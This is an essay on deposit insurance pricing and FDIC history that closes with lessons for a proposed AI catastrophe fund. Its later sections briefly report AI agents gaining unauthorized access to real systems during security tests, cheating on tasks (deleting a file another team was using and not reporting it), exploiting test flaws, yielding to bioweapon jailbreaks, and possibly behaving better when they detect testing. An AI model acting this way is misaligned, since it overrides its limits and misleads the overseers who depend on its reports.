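In *The Fair Value of the Federal Deposit Insurance Guarantee*, a working paper for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Ruud (2007) inferred the volatility of a bank's assets from its share price. A bank's shares are worth only a small fraction of its assets, so a small percentage change in the value of the assets causes a much larger percentage change in the share price. In the example, shareholders own $80 million of $1.08 billion, or 7.4 percent. If the share price has a volatility of 40 percent, the assets have a volatility of about 3 percent. If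 share price volatility is 54 percent, asset volatility is 4 percent and the fair premium is more than eight times as high. This method works only for banks with traded shares, and Ruud notes that it becomes less accurate as a bank approaches insolvency.

An insurer that bases premiums on its best guess of each bank's volatility will collect too little on average, even if its guesses are right on average. Suppose it knows only that a bank's volatility is either 3 or 5 percent, with equal probability. Its best guess is 4 percent, which gives a premium of 4.3 basis points, but the average of the fair premiums at 3 and 5 percent is 7.2 basis points.

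*Pricing Deposit Insurance in the UK* (1995), a Bank of England study, emphasizes that the guarantee's value also depends on when supervisors close the bank. Ruud calls deposit insurance a "callable put" because the insurer can end the contract early by closing the bank. Ruud assumes annual inspections and sets the closing point where a bank's debts exceed its assets by 9 percent.

Ruud also assumes that banks short of capital gamble, raising the volatility of their assets by 60 percent. Without that assumption, the estimated value of the guarantee for the 231 banking companies in the sample falls from about $1.2 billion to $450 million. If volatility doubles instead, the value rises to $1.7 billion. Ruud acknowledges that nobody can estimate this behavior with much confidence.

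### One hundred banks and one bad year

An insurer that charged each bank a premium equal to the expected loss from its failure would still face correlated losses. Suppose it covers 100 banks with $1 billion of deposits each. Every bank has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and a failure costs the insurer 20 percent of the bank's deposits. Each bank therefore pays 20 basis points of its deposits a year, and the insurer collects $200 million.

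If the banks fail independently, five or more will fail in the same year only about once in 290 years. A modest fund could cover those losses. But suppose one year in 20 is a bad one, in which 16 percent of the banks fail. For the average to stay at 1 percent, only about 0.2 percent can fail in each of the other years.

| | Normal year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a year | 95% | 5% |
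| Share of banks that fail | 0.21% | 16% |
| Losses (basis points of deposits) | 4.2 | 320 |
| Premiums (basis points) | 20 | 20 |
| Change in the fund (basis points) | +15.8 | −300 |

The fund gains 300 basis points over nineteen normal years and loses them in the bad year, so the premium balances only if the fund can grow to about 3 percent of deposits. Losses on this scale are plausible, since the FDIC charged its fund about 230 basis points of insured deposits for losses in 2008 and 2009.

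Suppose the law caps the fund at 125 basis points, as it effectively did from 1996 to 2006. The fund reaches the cap after eight years, and premiums then fall to about 4 basis points, just enough to cover losses in normal years. When the bad year comes, the fund drops to about −190 basis points, a deficit of $1.9 billion. To return to the cap within eight years, the surviving banks would have to pay about 44 basis points a year. The cap moves payments from the years before the crisis to the years after it, without lowering what banks pay in the long run.

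Removing the cap is not enough either, because a bad year can come before the fund has saved enough to cover it. A fund that starts at zero has only a 38 percent chance of getting 19 normal years in a row, so the first bad year will probably make it insolvent even though its premiums are exactly right. Such an insurer needs a large starting balance or a reliable lender, such as the Treasury.

The same problem affects pension insurance. The UK's Pension Protection Fund pays pensions when an employer becomes insolvent and its pension scheme is short of money. *Financial Risks and the Pension Protection Fund* (2011) describes a simulation by David McCarthy and Anthony Neuberger in which pension schemes hold two-thirds of their assets in shares, so a stock market crash leaves them short just when more employers are going bankrupt. McCarthy and Neuberger set premiums equal to the average yearly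 claim, 0.3 percent of liabilities, and found a real danger that the fund would become insolvent.

### Why a fair premium exceeds the expected loss

So far the fair premium in the example has equaled the expected loss, 20 basis points. Pennacchi (2009), in the conference paper *Deposit Insurance*, argues that this is too low. A company that insured the 100 banks would make small profits in most years and lose heavily in recessions, when its investors' other assets were also losing value. Investors would accept this risk only if they earned a profit on average. The part of the premium that provides this profit is called the systematic risk premium.

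Bond prices are evidence of this charge. Suppose a five-year Treasury note pays 4 percent and a bank's uninsured note pays 6 percent. The extra 2 percentage points compensate investors for the bank's default risk, so they are also roughly the fair price of insuring the note. Studies of corporate bonds find that this extra interest is larger than expected losses from default.

Suppose investors in the example care one and a half times as much about a dollar lost in a bad year as about the average dollar. They will price insurance as if the chance of a bad year were 7.5 percent instead of 5 percent. Economists call these adjusted figures risk-neutral probabilities. The fair premium for the 100 banks is then 7.5 percent of 320 basis points plus 92.5 percent of 4.2, or about 28 basis points. About 8 of those basis points are the systematic risk premium.

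This charge should differ among banks. Suppose one bank has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, good or bad. Another never fails in a normal year but has a 20 percent chance of failing in a bad one, so its average is also 1 percent. Both have an expected loss of 20 basis points, but the fair premium is 20 basis points for the first and 30 for the second. If both pay 20, the second bank gets a subsidy worth $1 million a year on $1 billion of deposits, and the first has a reason to copy it. As more banks do so, more of them will fail in the next recession. *Measuring Systematic Risk*, a talk by Pennacchi, makes the same case for basing premiums on risk-neutral probabilities.

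Charging for expected losses can even make a more dangerous bank look safer. Assets that do badly in recessions usually earn more on average, because investors would not hold them otherwise. The bank in the earlier example has assets worth 108 percent of deposits, with a volatility of 5 percent. Merton's formula gives a premium of 13.9 basis points whatever the assets earn on average, because their market value already reflects how much investors dislike recession losses. If the assets are expected to earn 1 percentage point more than safe government debt, the bank's expected loss is only 8.7 basis points. If they are expected to earn 2 points more because they are more exposed to recessions, the expected loss falls to 5.2 basis points, so the bank would pay less despite its greater exposure.

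### How a reserve target removes the charge

If the 100 banks paid 28 basis points, the fund would grow by an average of 8 basis points of deposits a year after paying for the losses in every bad year. In a century it would reach about 8 percent of deposits, before interest. Pennacchi accepts this result and would send the profits to the Treasury to compensate taxpayers for covering losses in recessions.

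An insurer with a reserve target cannot keep the extra 8 basis points. To hold the reserve ratio near any fixed level, it has to return them through rebates or lower rates, so in the long run banks pay only for expected losses. A higher target helps the fund survive a crisis, but it does not make banks pay the extra charge. Pennacchi also objects that the fund's balance reflects past premiums and losses, while a fair premium depends only on future losses.

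One could defend the target with Kaufman's point that surviving banks, not taxpayers, must refill the fund, so the industry as a whole gets no subsidy. Shaffer's estimate of the extra return bank shareholders would want for this risk fits that view.

Pennacchi doubts that banks, rather than taxpayers, pay when losses are severe. In September 2008, Citigroup agreed to buy Wachovia, a large failing bank, with the FDIC's help. The next day the Treasury relaxed a limit on how much of an acquired bank's losses the buyer could deduct from its taxes. Wells Fargo then made a higher offer that needed no help from the FDIC, so the rescue cost the insurance fund nothing. But Pennacchi estimates that the new rule was worth about $19.4 billion to Wells Fargo and Wachovia in taxes the government gave up, probably more than the FDIC's assistance to Citigroup would have been.

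Even if the surviving banks paid in full, banks likely to fail in recessions would still get a subsidy from the others, because a failed bank does not help refill the fund.

### Estimates of the gap

Ruud's paper estimates both the expected loss and the fair value of the FDIC's guarantee for a sample of 231 companies, which held about 30 percent of the deposits at insured banks. The model projected that their failures would cost the FDIC $875 million over five years, while the fair value of the guarantee was about $1.2 billion. The $875 million is undiscounted, and most of the losses come late in the period. Discounting them at 5 percent would reduce the expected loss to a little over $700 million, making the fair value about two-thirds higher.

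Extending the estimate to all banks gave a fair value of about $4 billion for the five years from the end of 2004 to the end of 2009, or roughly 2 basis points of insured deposits a year. Over those years, the FDIC charged its fund about $100 billion for losses. These losses alone don't prove the estimate wrong, since a rare crisis can cost far more than the average year, but Ruud's inputs came from a calm period. The model used a stock market volatility of 11 percent, based on recent years, although Ruud notes that the long-run figure was 18 percent.

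The economists Darrell Duffie, Robert Jarrow, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Wei Yang used market prices in 2003 to produce much higher estimates, in which the insurance could be worth as much as 40 to 90 basis points. Most banks were paying nothing at the time, so nearly all of that would have been a subsidy. Pennacchi cites their study as evidence that the systematic part of a fair premium can be large.

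Ruud's figure is an average and the others are at the high end, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. *Bank Deposit Insurance and Business Cycles*, another paper by Pennacchi, estimated fair rates for 42 banks between 1987 and 1996 and found that most were low but a small minority were much higher.

In *The pricing of deposit insurance in the presence of systematic risk*, Lee, Lin and Tsai (2015) added correlations between banks' assets to Merton's model. They concluded that premiums based only on each bank's own risk of failure are too low, and that large banks should pay higher rates than small ones.

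The think tank AIER, a critic of the FDIC, judges past premiums by a simpler benchmark, the fund's average losses (about 5 basis points of deposits a year) plus expenses. By that standard, banks paid too little from 1950 to 1980 and from 1997 to 2008, and too much from 1981 to 1996. But an average of past losses leaves out the systematic risk premium. If Ruud's ratio applied to the fund's whole history, a fair charge would have been about 8 basis points before expenses, so AIER probably understates how often banks paid too little.

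### Charging for a share of joint failures

The systematic risk premium depends on when a bank fails. Some economists would also charge for the harm a bank does by failing at the same time as others. Other banks are the natural buyers of a failed bank's assets, but many of them are also short of money in a crisis, so the insurer gets less for the assets. Suppose a failure costs the insurer 20 percent of deposits in a normal year but 30 percent in a bad one. The table shows the fair premiums, in basis points, for the two banks above.

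| What the premium covers | Bank that can fail in any year | Bank that fails only in bad years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, at 20% per failure | 20 | 20 |
| The same, plus the systematic risk premium | 20 | 30 |
| The same, with failures costing 30% in bad years | 21 | 45 |

*Systemic risk and deposit insurance premiums* (Acharya, Santos and Yorulmazer, 2010) analyzes several ways to include the risk of banks failing together in their premiums. Acharya has also argued that banks should pay for this risk continuously, however full the insurance fund is, so that they take the cost of future failures into account in good times.

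Dividing the cost of a crisis among banks is hard. Suppose bank X's failure costs the fund $200 million and, half the time, brings down bank Y, which costs another $200 million. Y never fails otherwise. Each time X fails, the fund loses $300 million on average. If each bank pays for its own losses, X pays $200 million and Y pays $100 million. That is fair as insurance, but it gives X no incentive to avoid bringing down Y. If each bank instead pays for all the losses that would not have happened without it, X pays $300 million and Y still pays $100 million, so the fund collects $100 million more than it loses.

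A compromise is to charge each bank the average amount it adds when the banks are added one at a time, in every possible order. X then pays $250 million and Y pays $50 million. With thousands of banks, the calculation requires a model of how every failure affects the others. Staum (2012), in *Systemic risk components and deposit insurance premia*, warns that the methods investors use to divide up a portfolio's risk apply only partly to a banking system, which can have a more complicated structure.

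The insurer would also have little data. In the example, there is a 36 percent chance that 20 years of records would include no bad year, in which case the bank that fails only in bad years would have no recorded failures.

Market prices could fill some of the gap, because investors look ahead and charge for recession risk. In October 2008 the British Treasury began guaranteeing banks' new debt for a fee of 50 basis points plus the previous year's typical market price for insuring that bank's debt. The FDIC also guaranteed bank debt that autumn, but it charged every bank the same fee for debt of the same maturity.

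Market prices can be especially misleading about the risk of banks failing together. Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh, in *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, compared the cost of insuring against a fall in individual bank stocks with that of insuring against a fall in the whole financial sector. During the 2007–2009 crisis, the gap between the two grew to four times its earlier level. They attribute this to investors' belief that the government would not let the whole sector collapse. An insurer that relied on these prices would undercharge for joint failures, which are the ones it most needs to price.

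Pennacchi would also consider letting private insurers cover the first losses on a bank, with the government covering catastrophes. The FDIC's *Privatizing Deposit Insurance* (2007) had rejected full privatization, partly because it was unrealistic to expect a government to stand aside when a failure threatened the whole economy. It also cited the collapse of private deposit insurance plans in Ohio and Maryland in 1985 and in Rhode Island in 1991, with weak supervision as a major cause.

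Charging for joint failure is also politically difficult, because banks in one region often fail together and so the charge would sometimes depend on location. Pennacchi quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who doubted in 1993 that a government could charge banks in Texas more than banks in Idaho without an outcry. Investors routinely charge banks in some places more than others, and a bank that disagrees with them can try to prove them wrong.

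### Incentives and private information

A badly measured charge could make crises worse. If the insurer estimates correlations from ordinary years, banks will prefer assets that move independently in ordinary years and collapse together in a severe recession. Something similar happened with credit ratings, which reflect how likely a security is to default but not when. Pennacchi cites Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford, who argue that relying on ratings led to securities with far too much recession risk.

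Banks may also have an incentive to take the same risks as one another. If a government closes a bank that fails alone but rescues banks when many are in trouble, each bank is safer doing what the others do. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) call this problem "too many to fail." To remove this incentive, a charge for joint failure would have to outweigh the value of the expected rescue.

Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor (1992) raised a more basic doubt in *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?* A bank knows more about its own risk than the insurer does, but the insurer could try to make banks reveal it by offering a choice, such as a low premium with a high capital requirement or a high premium with a low one. Safe banks are supposed to choose the first and risky banks the second.

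Suppose the first contract requires capital of 10 percent of assets and charges 2 basis points, the fair premium for a safe bank. The second requires 6 percent and charges 10 basis points, the fair premium for a risky bank. With 10 percent capital, the risky bank's fair premium would be 5 basis points, so if it took the first contract, it would pay 2 basis points for insurance worth 5. The capital requirement would deter it only if the additional capital cost it more than the 3 basis points it gained. But in a competitive market with fairly priced insurance, capital costs a bank no more than deposits do, after adjusting for risk, so the requirement wouldn't stop the risky bank from taking the safe bank's contract.

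The choice can work if deposits are especially profitable. If the bank earns an extra 1 percent on every dollar of deposits, it loses 4 basis points by replacing 4 percent of its funding with capital, and it will choose the second contract. But that extra profit has to come from a subsidy or from limits on competition. Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor therefore saw a conflict between deregulating banks and charging them fairly.

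Their result applies to an insurer that relies on banks to sort themselves by risk. The FDIC also has examiners, who can discover some of what a bank wants to hide, and it can punish banks for false reports. The problem is probably worse for joint failures, because examiners look at banks one at a time and a bank may not know how closely its loans resemble its rivals'.

### What the FDIC has adopted

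The FDIC has done more to prepare for banks failing together than to charge banks for that risk. Its 2 percent target should help the fund pay for a crisis, but the simulation behind the target included no payment to taxpayers for backing the fund.

Option models similarly leave out the risk that the insurer can't pay. *The Implied Bank Insurance Fund Under Credit Risk*, which studies forty large bank holding companies, splits the premium into a part for the protection the fund can provide from its own assets and a part for the money it might have to find elsewhere. In the example with a cap, the fund can cover only 125 of the 320 basis points lost in a bad year. Someone else covers the rest, at least until the banks can repay it, but the fund receives all the premiums.

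Some of the FDIC's pricing reflects joint failure indirectly. The FDIC based both the large-bank scorecard and the small-bank model mainly on banks that got into trouble in waves, so both give some weight to the risk of failing in a crisis. The FDIC did not design them to separate that risk from other risks.

Neither formula measures how closely a bank's performance follows that of other banks or the economy, or adds a charge above expected losses for that risk. Jokivuolle and Pennacchi write in a VoxEU column that few if any national deposit insurers do so.

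The formulas also take little account of how much a single failure could deplete the fund. American Banker's *Viewpoint* proposed an extra charge for the largest banks for this reason, comparing them to a borrower so big that its default would damage the lender. Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the fund 8.5 percent of the bank's assets. At that rate, the failure of a bank with $1 trillion of assets would cost $85 billion, more than half of the fund's balance in mid-2026. Such a bank pays the same initial rate as a $50 billion bank with the same total score.

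## What carries over from banks to AI developers

Pressure to charge banks less runs through the FDIC's whole history. The table lists seven cases.

| Year | Who wanted lower premiums | What became of the rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934–35 | FDIC staff, to protect banks' earnings | They left crisis years out of the loss record, and Congress set a quarter of the full rate | Few banks failed for decades, so even this rate came to look too high |
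| 1950 | Bankers | The 8.3-basis-point rate stayed in the law, but Congress ordered rebates | Banks got back $6.7 billion by 1983, and the fund was $7.0 billion short in 1991 |
| 1995–96 | Trade groups and most banks | The 1.25 percent target became a ceiling | Most banks paid nothing until the end of 2006 |
| 2006 | Banks | Congress ended the zero rate but granted credits and promised dividends | Banks paid less than 1 basis point in 2007, and the fund stood at −$20.9 billion at the end of 2009 |
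| 2009 | Most of some 14,000 commenters | The FDIC cut a special assessment from about $15 billion to $5.5 billion | The fund fell below zero, and banks had to pay three years of premiums early |
| 2011 | Some safe banks, and banks with few deposits | The FDIC kept a minimum rate above zero and refused to cap premiums | The reserve ratio passed its legal minimum in 2018, two years early |
| 2026 | Community banks' trade group | The FDIC proposed a cut before the fund reached the 2 percent that its 2022 plan called for | The FDIC had apparently adopted no final rule by early December |

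Banks asked for relief when the fund looked full, because it seemed to need no more money, and again when it was nearly empty, because they could least afford to pay. The FDIC resisted these requests in 2011, when the financial crisis was recent, Congress had just raised the fund's legal minimum, and bankers had asked for steady premiums. The managers of an AI fund would start in a weaker position to resist because they would have no past loss to cite.

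The cases suggest five rules for such a fund: no ceiling on its size, no zero rate, no rebates, a premium base that is hard to avoid, and automatic rebuilding after a loss. The record also contains an argument against each rule.

### Five rules for an AI fund

A ceiling did the most harm between 1996 and 2006. But banks won their rebate in 1950 without one, and no ceiling applied in 2026 either. Leaving a ceiling out of the law removes the legal argument for a cut but not the political one. Specifying in the law how large a loss the fund should be able to cover might also help. Anyone who wanted a cut would then have to argue about the size of that loss instead of pointing to the fund's balance.

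A minimum rate is useful mainly because it makes newcomers pay. If the rate could fall to zero, a new AI company could train a frontier model without having paid anything into the fund that covered it, much as new banks got free insurance after 1996. A minimum doesn't ensure that the fund is large enough, since the FDIC's fund became insolvent in 1991 even though every bank had always paid something.

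A complete ban on rebates would go too far. Banks may turn out to have overpaid for the 2023 rescue by about 10 percent, and keeping the excess would be hard to justify. The rebates that began in 1950 were different because they returned money that the fund would need for later losses. An AI fund could return what it had overcollected for a known loss and still keep what it saved in years with few losses.

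Widening the premium base in 2011 pushed some business to foreign banks' uninsured branches, which don't pay premiums. An AI fee on computing power might similarly lead developers to train abroad or keep each training run just below the fee's threshold. A fee on sales to American customers would be harder to escape, but it would miss models that developers use only internally. Those models carry risks too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment by an independent evaluation group, examined the danger that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. Basing the fee on both computing power and sales would leave fewer gaps than using either alone.

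Automatic rebuilding has the best record of the five. After deposit growth, rather than losses, pushed the reserve ratio below its minimum in 2020, the ratio recovered well before the legal deadline. But after the losses of 2008 and 2009, the FDIC and Congress extended the deadline more than once. A stricter rule would have taken more money from banks in the middle of a recession. After an AI catastrophe, the surviving developers might need decades to rebuild a fund.

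### Five payers instead of four thousand

The FDIC insures about 4,200 institutions, while a fund for frontier AI might have five members. After 140 banks failed in 2009, thousands of others were still paying premiums. If one of five equal developers failed, the fund would lose a fifth of its income just when it needed the money. The market is also concentrated, with three companies' models accounting for more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

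Five AI developers might be able to monitor one another, which Shaffer doubted 9,000 banks could do. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law so that the developers could agree on safety practices. However, such a small group could also quite easily agree on what to ask of the agency that set their fees.

The FDIC could fit its small-bank formula to hundreds of failures, whereas AI developers have had near-misses but no catastrophe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases, so it later scanned roughly 481 million. A fee based on the number of reported incidents would therefore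 penalize developers that search more thoroughly.

Bank examiners have a legal right to enter a bank, and regulators can close it against its owners' wishes. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited bank supervisors as a precedent when he proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators such as METR lasting, employee-like access. SE Gyges responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

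In October Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors and gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can still redact confidential information. Under the terms described in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators may disclose whether it redacted anything and whether their findings depended on what it removed. This is much better than no access, but it depends on an agreement with the company being examined.

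Legal access alone is not enough, since examiners rated Signature Bank satisfactory until the day before it failed. But a bad bank rating sets off a known series of restrictions that can end in closure, and AI developers face no such set process. The federal government has some power over them. CSIS mentions that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, but that was a separate political decision, not an automatic response to an examiner's finding.

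Banking and AI differ most in what happens after a large loss. On one day in December 2009, the surviving banks paid the FDIC $45.7 billion. An AI catastrophe might come from a flaw that several developers' models share, or it might lead governments to restrict all developers, so the survivors could lose their income when they had to pay for the loss. In the worst case, human extinction, insurance could not cover the loss because nobody would be left to compensate. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5 percent, and a tenth of respondents put it at 25 percent or higher. A fee could still discourage developers from taking that risk, but it would be a tax rather than an insurance premium.

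### Scoring developers without failures

The FDIC came closest to the problem of pricing AI risk when it developed its scorecard for large banks. By 2011, too few large banks had failed for the FDIC to price their risk from past failures, so its analysts ranked the banks by judgement and fitted the scorecard to that ranking.

The analysts were ranking about 110 banks, and a crisis had just shown them which ones were in trouble. With only five AI developers, a regression on the scorecard's seven measures could reproduce almost any ranking exactly, including a wrong one, so an insurer would have to choose the weights by judgement as well. It would also need data to score each developer on each measure.

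Examiners' ratings make up 30 percent of a bank's performance score. The nearest equivalent for AI is an outside review, such as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The three METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. However, they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or training, and found the company's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling misalignment out. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing.

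An insurer could not rely on such a verdict for long. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can finish alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, it would grow more than twentyfold in the 18 months that can pass between two bank examinations, so limited ability is a poor reason for a low fee. METR's November review shows how soon a verdict can come into question. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

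Setting a fee also requires a numerical estimate of the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its main claims as "low," "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely." If one reader takes "unlikely" to mean one in 100 and another takes it to mean one in 1,000, the fees they set will differ tenfold.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The auditors' reports could give an insurer a first set of ratings across the industry. But the commitment is voluntary, the companies will do the hiring, and the minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until a month later. Unless the auditors also use the same rating scale, an insurer will have trouble telling a careful developer from one with a lenient auditor.

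Test results could fill other cells, much as troubled loans do for a bank. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

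The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured cheating in tests of hacking skill a few months earlier. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives AISI's results, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives Gray Swan's figure for Anthropic. The table shows what would happen if an insurer set fees in proportion to these rates.

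| Test | OpenAI's model | Anthropic's model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6% | Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1% | OpenAI pays 1.4 times as much as Anthropic |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% | Anthropic pays 5 times as much as OpenAI |

The models in the second row are newer, so part of the reversal may reflect real improvement at OpenAI. The tests also differ, and without a record of losses, an insurer can't tell which of them better predicts a catastrophe. Scores also vary among a single developer's models. In Gray Swan's tests, Google's rates were 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An insurer would have to decide whether to base the company's fee on its worst model, its most capable or its most widely used.

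Cheating makes other measurements less reliable too. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model that exploits a flaw in a test may appear to have an ability it lacks.

Even an accurate score can be a bad guide to price. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to bypass a model's safeguards and get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If fees were proportional to these rates, Google would pay about twice as much as OpenAI. But if each attempt were independent, a persistent attacker would be almost as likely to get through OpenAI's model as Google's. The probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 95 percent for OpenAI's model and 99.8 percent for Google's.

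The scorecard's estimate of the loss if a bank fails may be the easiest part to copy. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose adapting an exercise from the federal terrorism insurance program. Each year the Treasury describes an attack that has never happened, and insurers must estimate what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Total losses exceeded $240 billion in an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants. The program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

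A similar exercise for AI would give an insurer dollar figures for the size of a loss but not its likelihood, which matters just as much for the fee. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might be global and might set off other catastrophes, well beyond anything insurers have had to model for terrorism.

### An illustration: five developers and a $500 billion loss

Suppose five equally risky developers pay into a fund meant to cover one $500 billion loss. If the chance of that loss is 0.1 percent a year, the expected annual loss is $500 million and each developer owes $100 million a year. If the chance is 1 percent, each owes $1 billion a year. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real probability.

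For comparison, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026), or $68 billion a year at the same pace. The table assumes the fund earns 3 percent interest and has no other costs.

| Annual chance of the loss | Each developer's yearly fee | Share of $68 billion in revenue | Years to fill the fund | Chance that the loss comes first |
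|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 million | 0.15% | 116 | 11% |
| 1% | $1 billion | 1.5% | 47 | 38% |

If the fund earned no interest, filling it would take 1,000 years at the lower fee and 100 at the higher one. To fill it in ten years, each developer would have to pay about $10 billion a year, or 15 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

A company of Anthropic's size could afford either fair fee, but the higher one, $250 million a quarter, would have increased Anthropic's $567 million operating loss that quarter by 44 percent. A developer with annual revenue of $5 billion would owe a fifth of it at the higher rate, so equal fees would favour the largest companies. Smaller companies would owe less only if they were less dangerous.

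The fund would depend on borrowed money for decades. Suppose the loss came after five years of the higher fee, when the fund held about $27 billion, and ruined the developer that caused it. The other four developers would owe about $118 billion each. If the Treasury lent the money at 4 percent, interest alone would cost each of them $4.7 billion a year, or 7 percent of revenue at Anthropic's pace. This assumes that customers and governments still let them operate. By contrast, the FDIC entered the 2008 crisis with $52 billion, about half of the losses it charged to its fund over the next two years.

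The probability is likely more uncertain than the table shows. The two nuclear estimates that Trout compares, one in 400 and one in 20,000, differed fiftyfold. For the $500 billion loss, each developer's yearly fee would be $250 million under the first estimate and $5 million under the second.

The incentive to be careful would vary just as much. Suppose a developer could halve its risk by delaying a new model for extra tests, at a cost of a tenth of one month's revenue, or about $570 million. If the fee reflected the improvement, the developer would save $50 million a year at the lower rate and $500 million at the higher one. The savings would cover the cost of the delay in a little over a year at the higher rate, but would take more than 11 years at the lower one, long after the model was obsolete.

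Investors would charge much more than the expected loss. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, with payments that depend partly on an independent index of each developer's safety. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would want to be paid 10 to 14 percent a year, partly because a payout would probably coincide with a fall in AI shares. If five developers paid $10 million a year each, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most a thousandth of the loss in the example. With the same markup and a 1 percent chance of loss, covering the whole loss would cost each developer $5 billion to $7 billion a year.

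### How far to trust the precedent

The best argument for charging developers is that the public already insures them for free. Trout and colleagues point out that a government cannot credibly promise to withhold help after a disaster, and the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors supports this claim. Even a crude fee would make developers pay something toward protection that the government would probably have to provide anyway.

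Pricing by risk may be possible without past losses, provided someone can inspect the risk. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private companies, inspects each reactor site and can add a surcharge based on what it finds. According to Trout, its ratings correlate with federal regulators' reports and with the nuclear industry's safety index, which is usually private. Safety reports can change a plant's premium by as much as 40 percent.

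Trout and colleagues would price AI agents from tests in a similar way. Deliberate attacks on a system would show how much damage it could do, and trials under ordinary conditions would show how often it failed. Tests have an advantage over loss records because they measure the current model rather than its predecessors. But they work best for failures common enough to show up in a few hundred trials. A disaster with a probability of one in 1,000 a year would probably never appear, and Trout and colleagues would handle catastrophes separately. A model might also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's risk report lists this awareness among its limitations.

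Insurers also have a better record with dangers they have anticipated. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, Trout reports, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. After September 11, O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of coverage as before. An AI fund would force someone to estimate the danger every year, which might be useful even if the estimate was poor.

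Private insurers' reluctance to cover AI, however, suggests that its risks may be hard to price. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies, according to CSIS, and the specialist policies that do cover it have limits of $25 million to $50 million. CSIS says generative AI fails three standard tests of whether a risk is insurable: the largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and insurers cannot see what their customers are doing. A public insurer could bear a larger loss, but it would know no more about how often losses occur, and it could see what companies were doing only if the law gave it access.

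The most misleading lesson to draw from the bank precedent is that a premium formula can replace supervision. The FDIC's first risk-based rates differed by only 8 basis points, and there is little evidence that premiums have made banks choose safer loans. Examiners and the power to close banks probably had more effect. An AI scheme that copied the premium formula without inspection and the power to stop a dangerous project would copy only the weaker part of the system. The FDIC inspected banks from the start but did not charge them according to risk until 1993.
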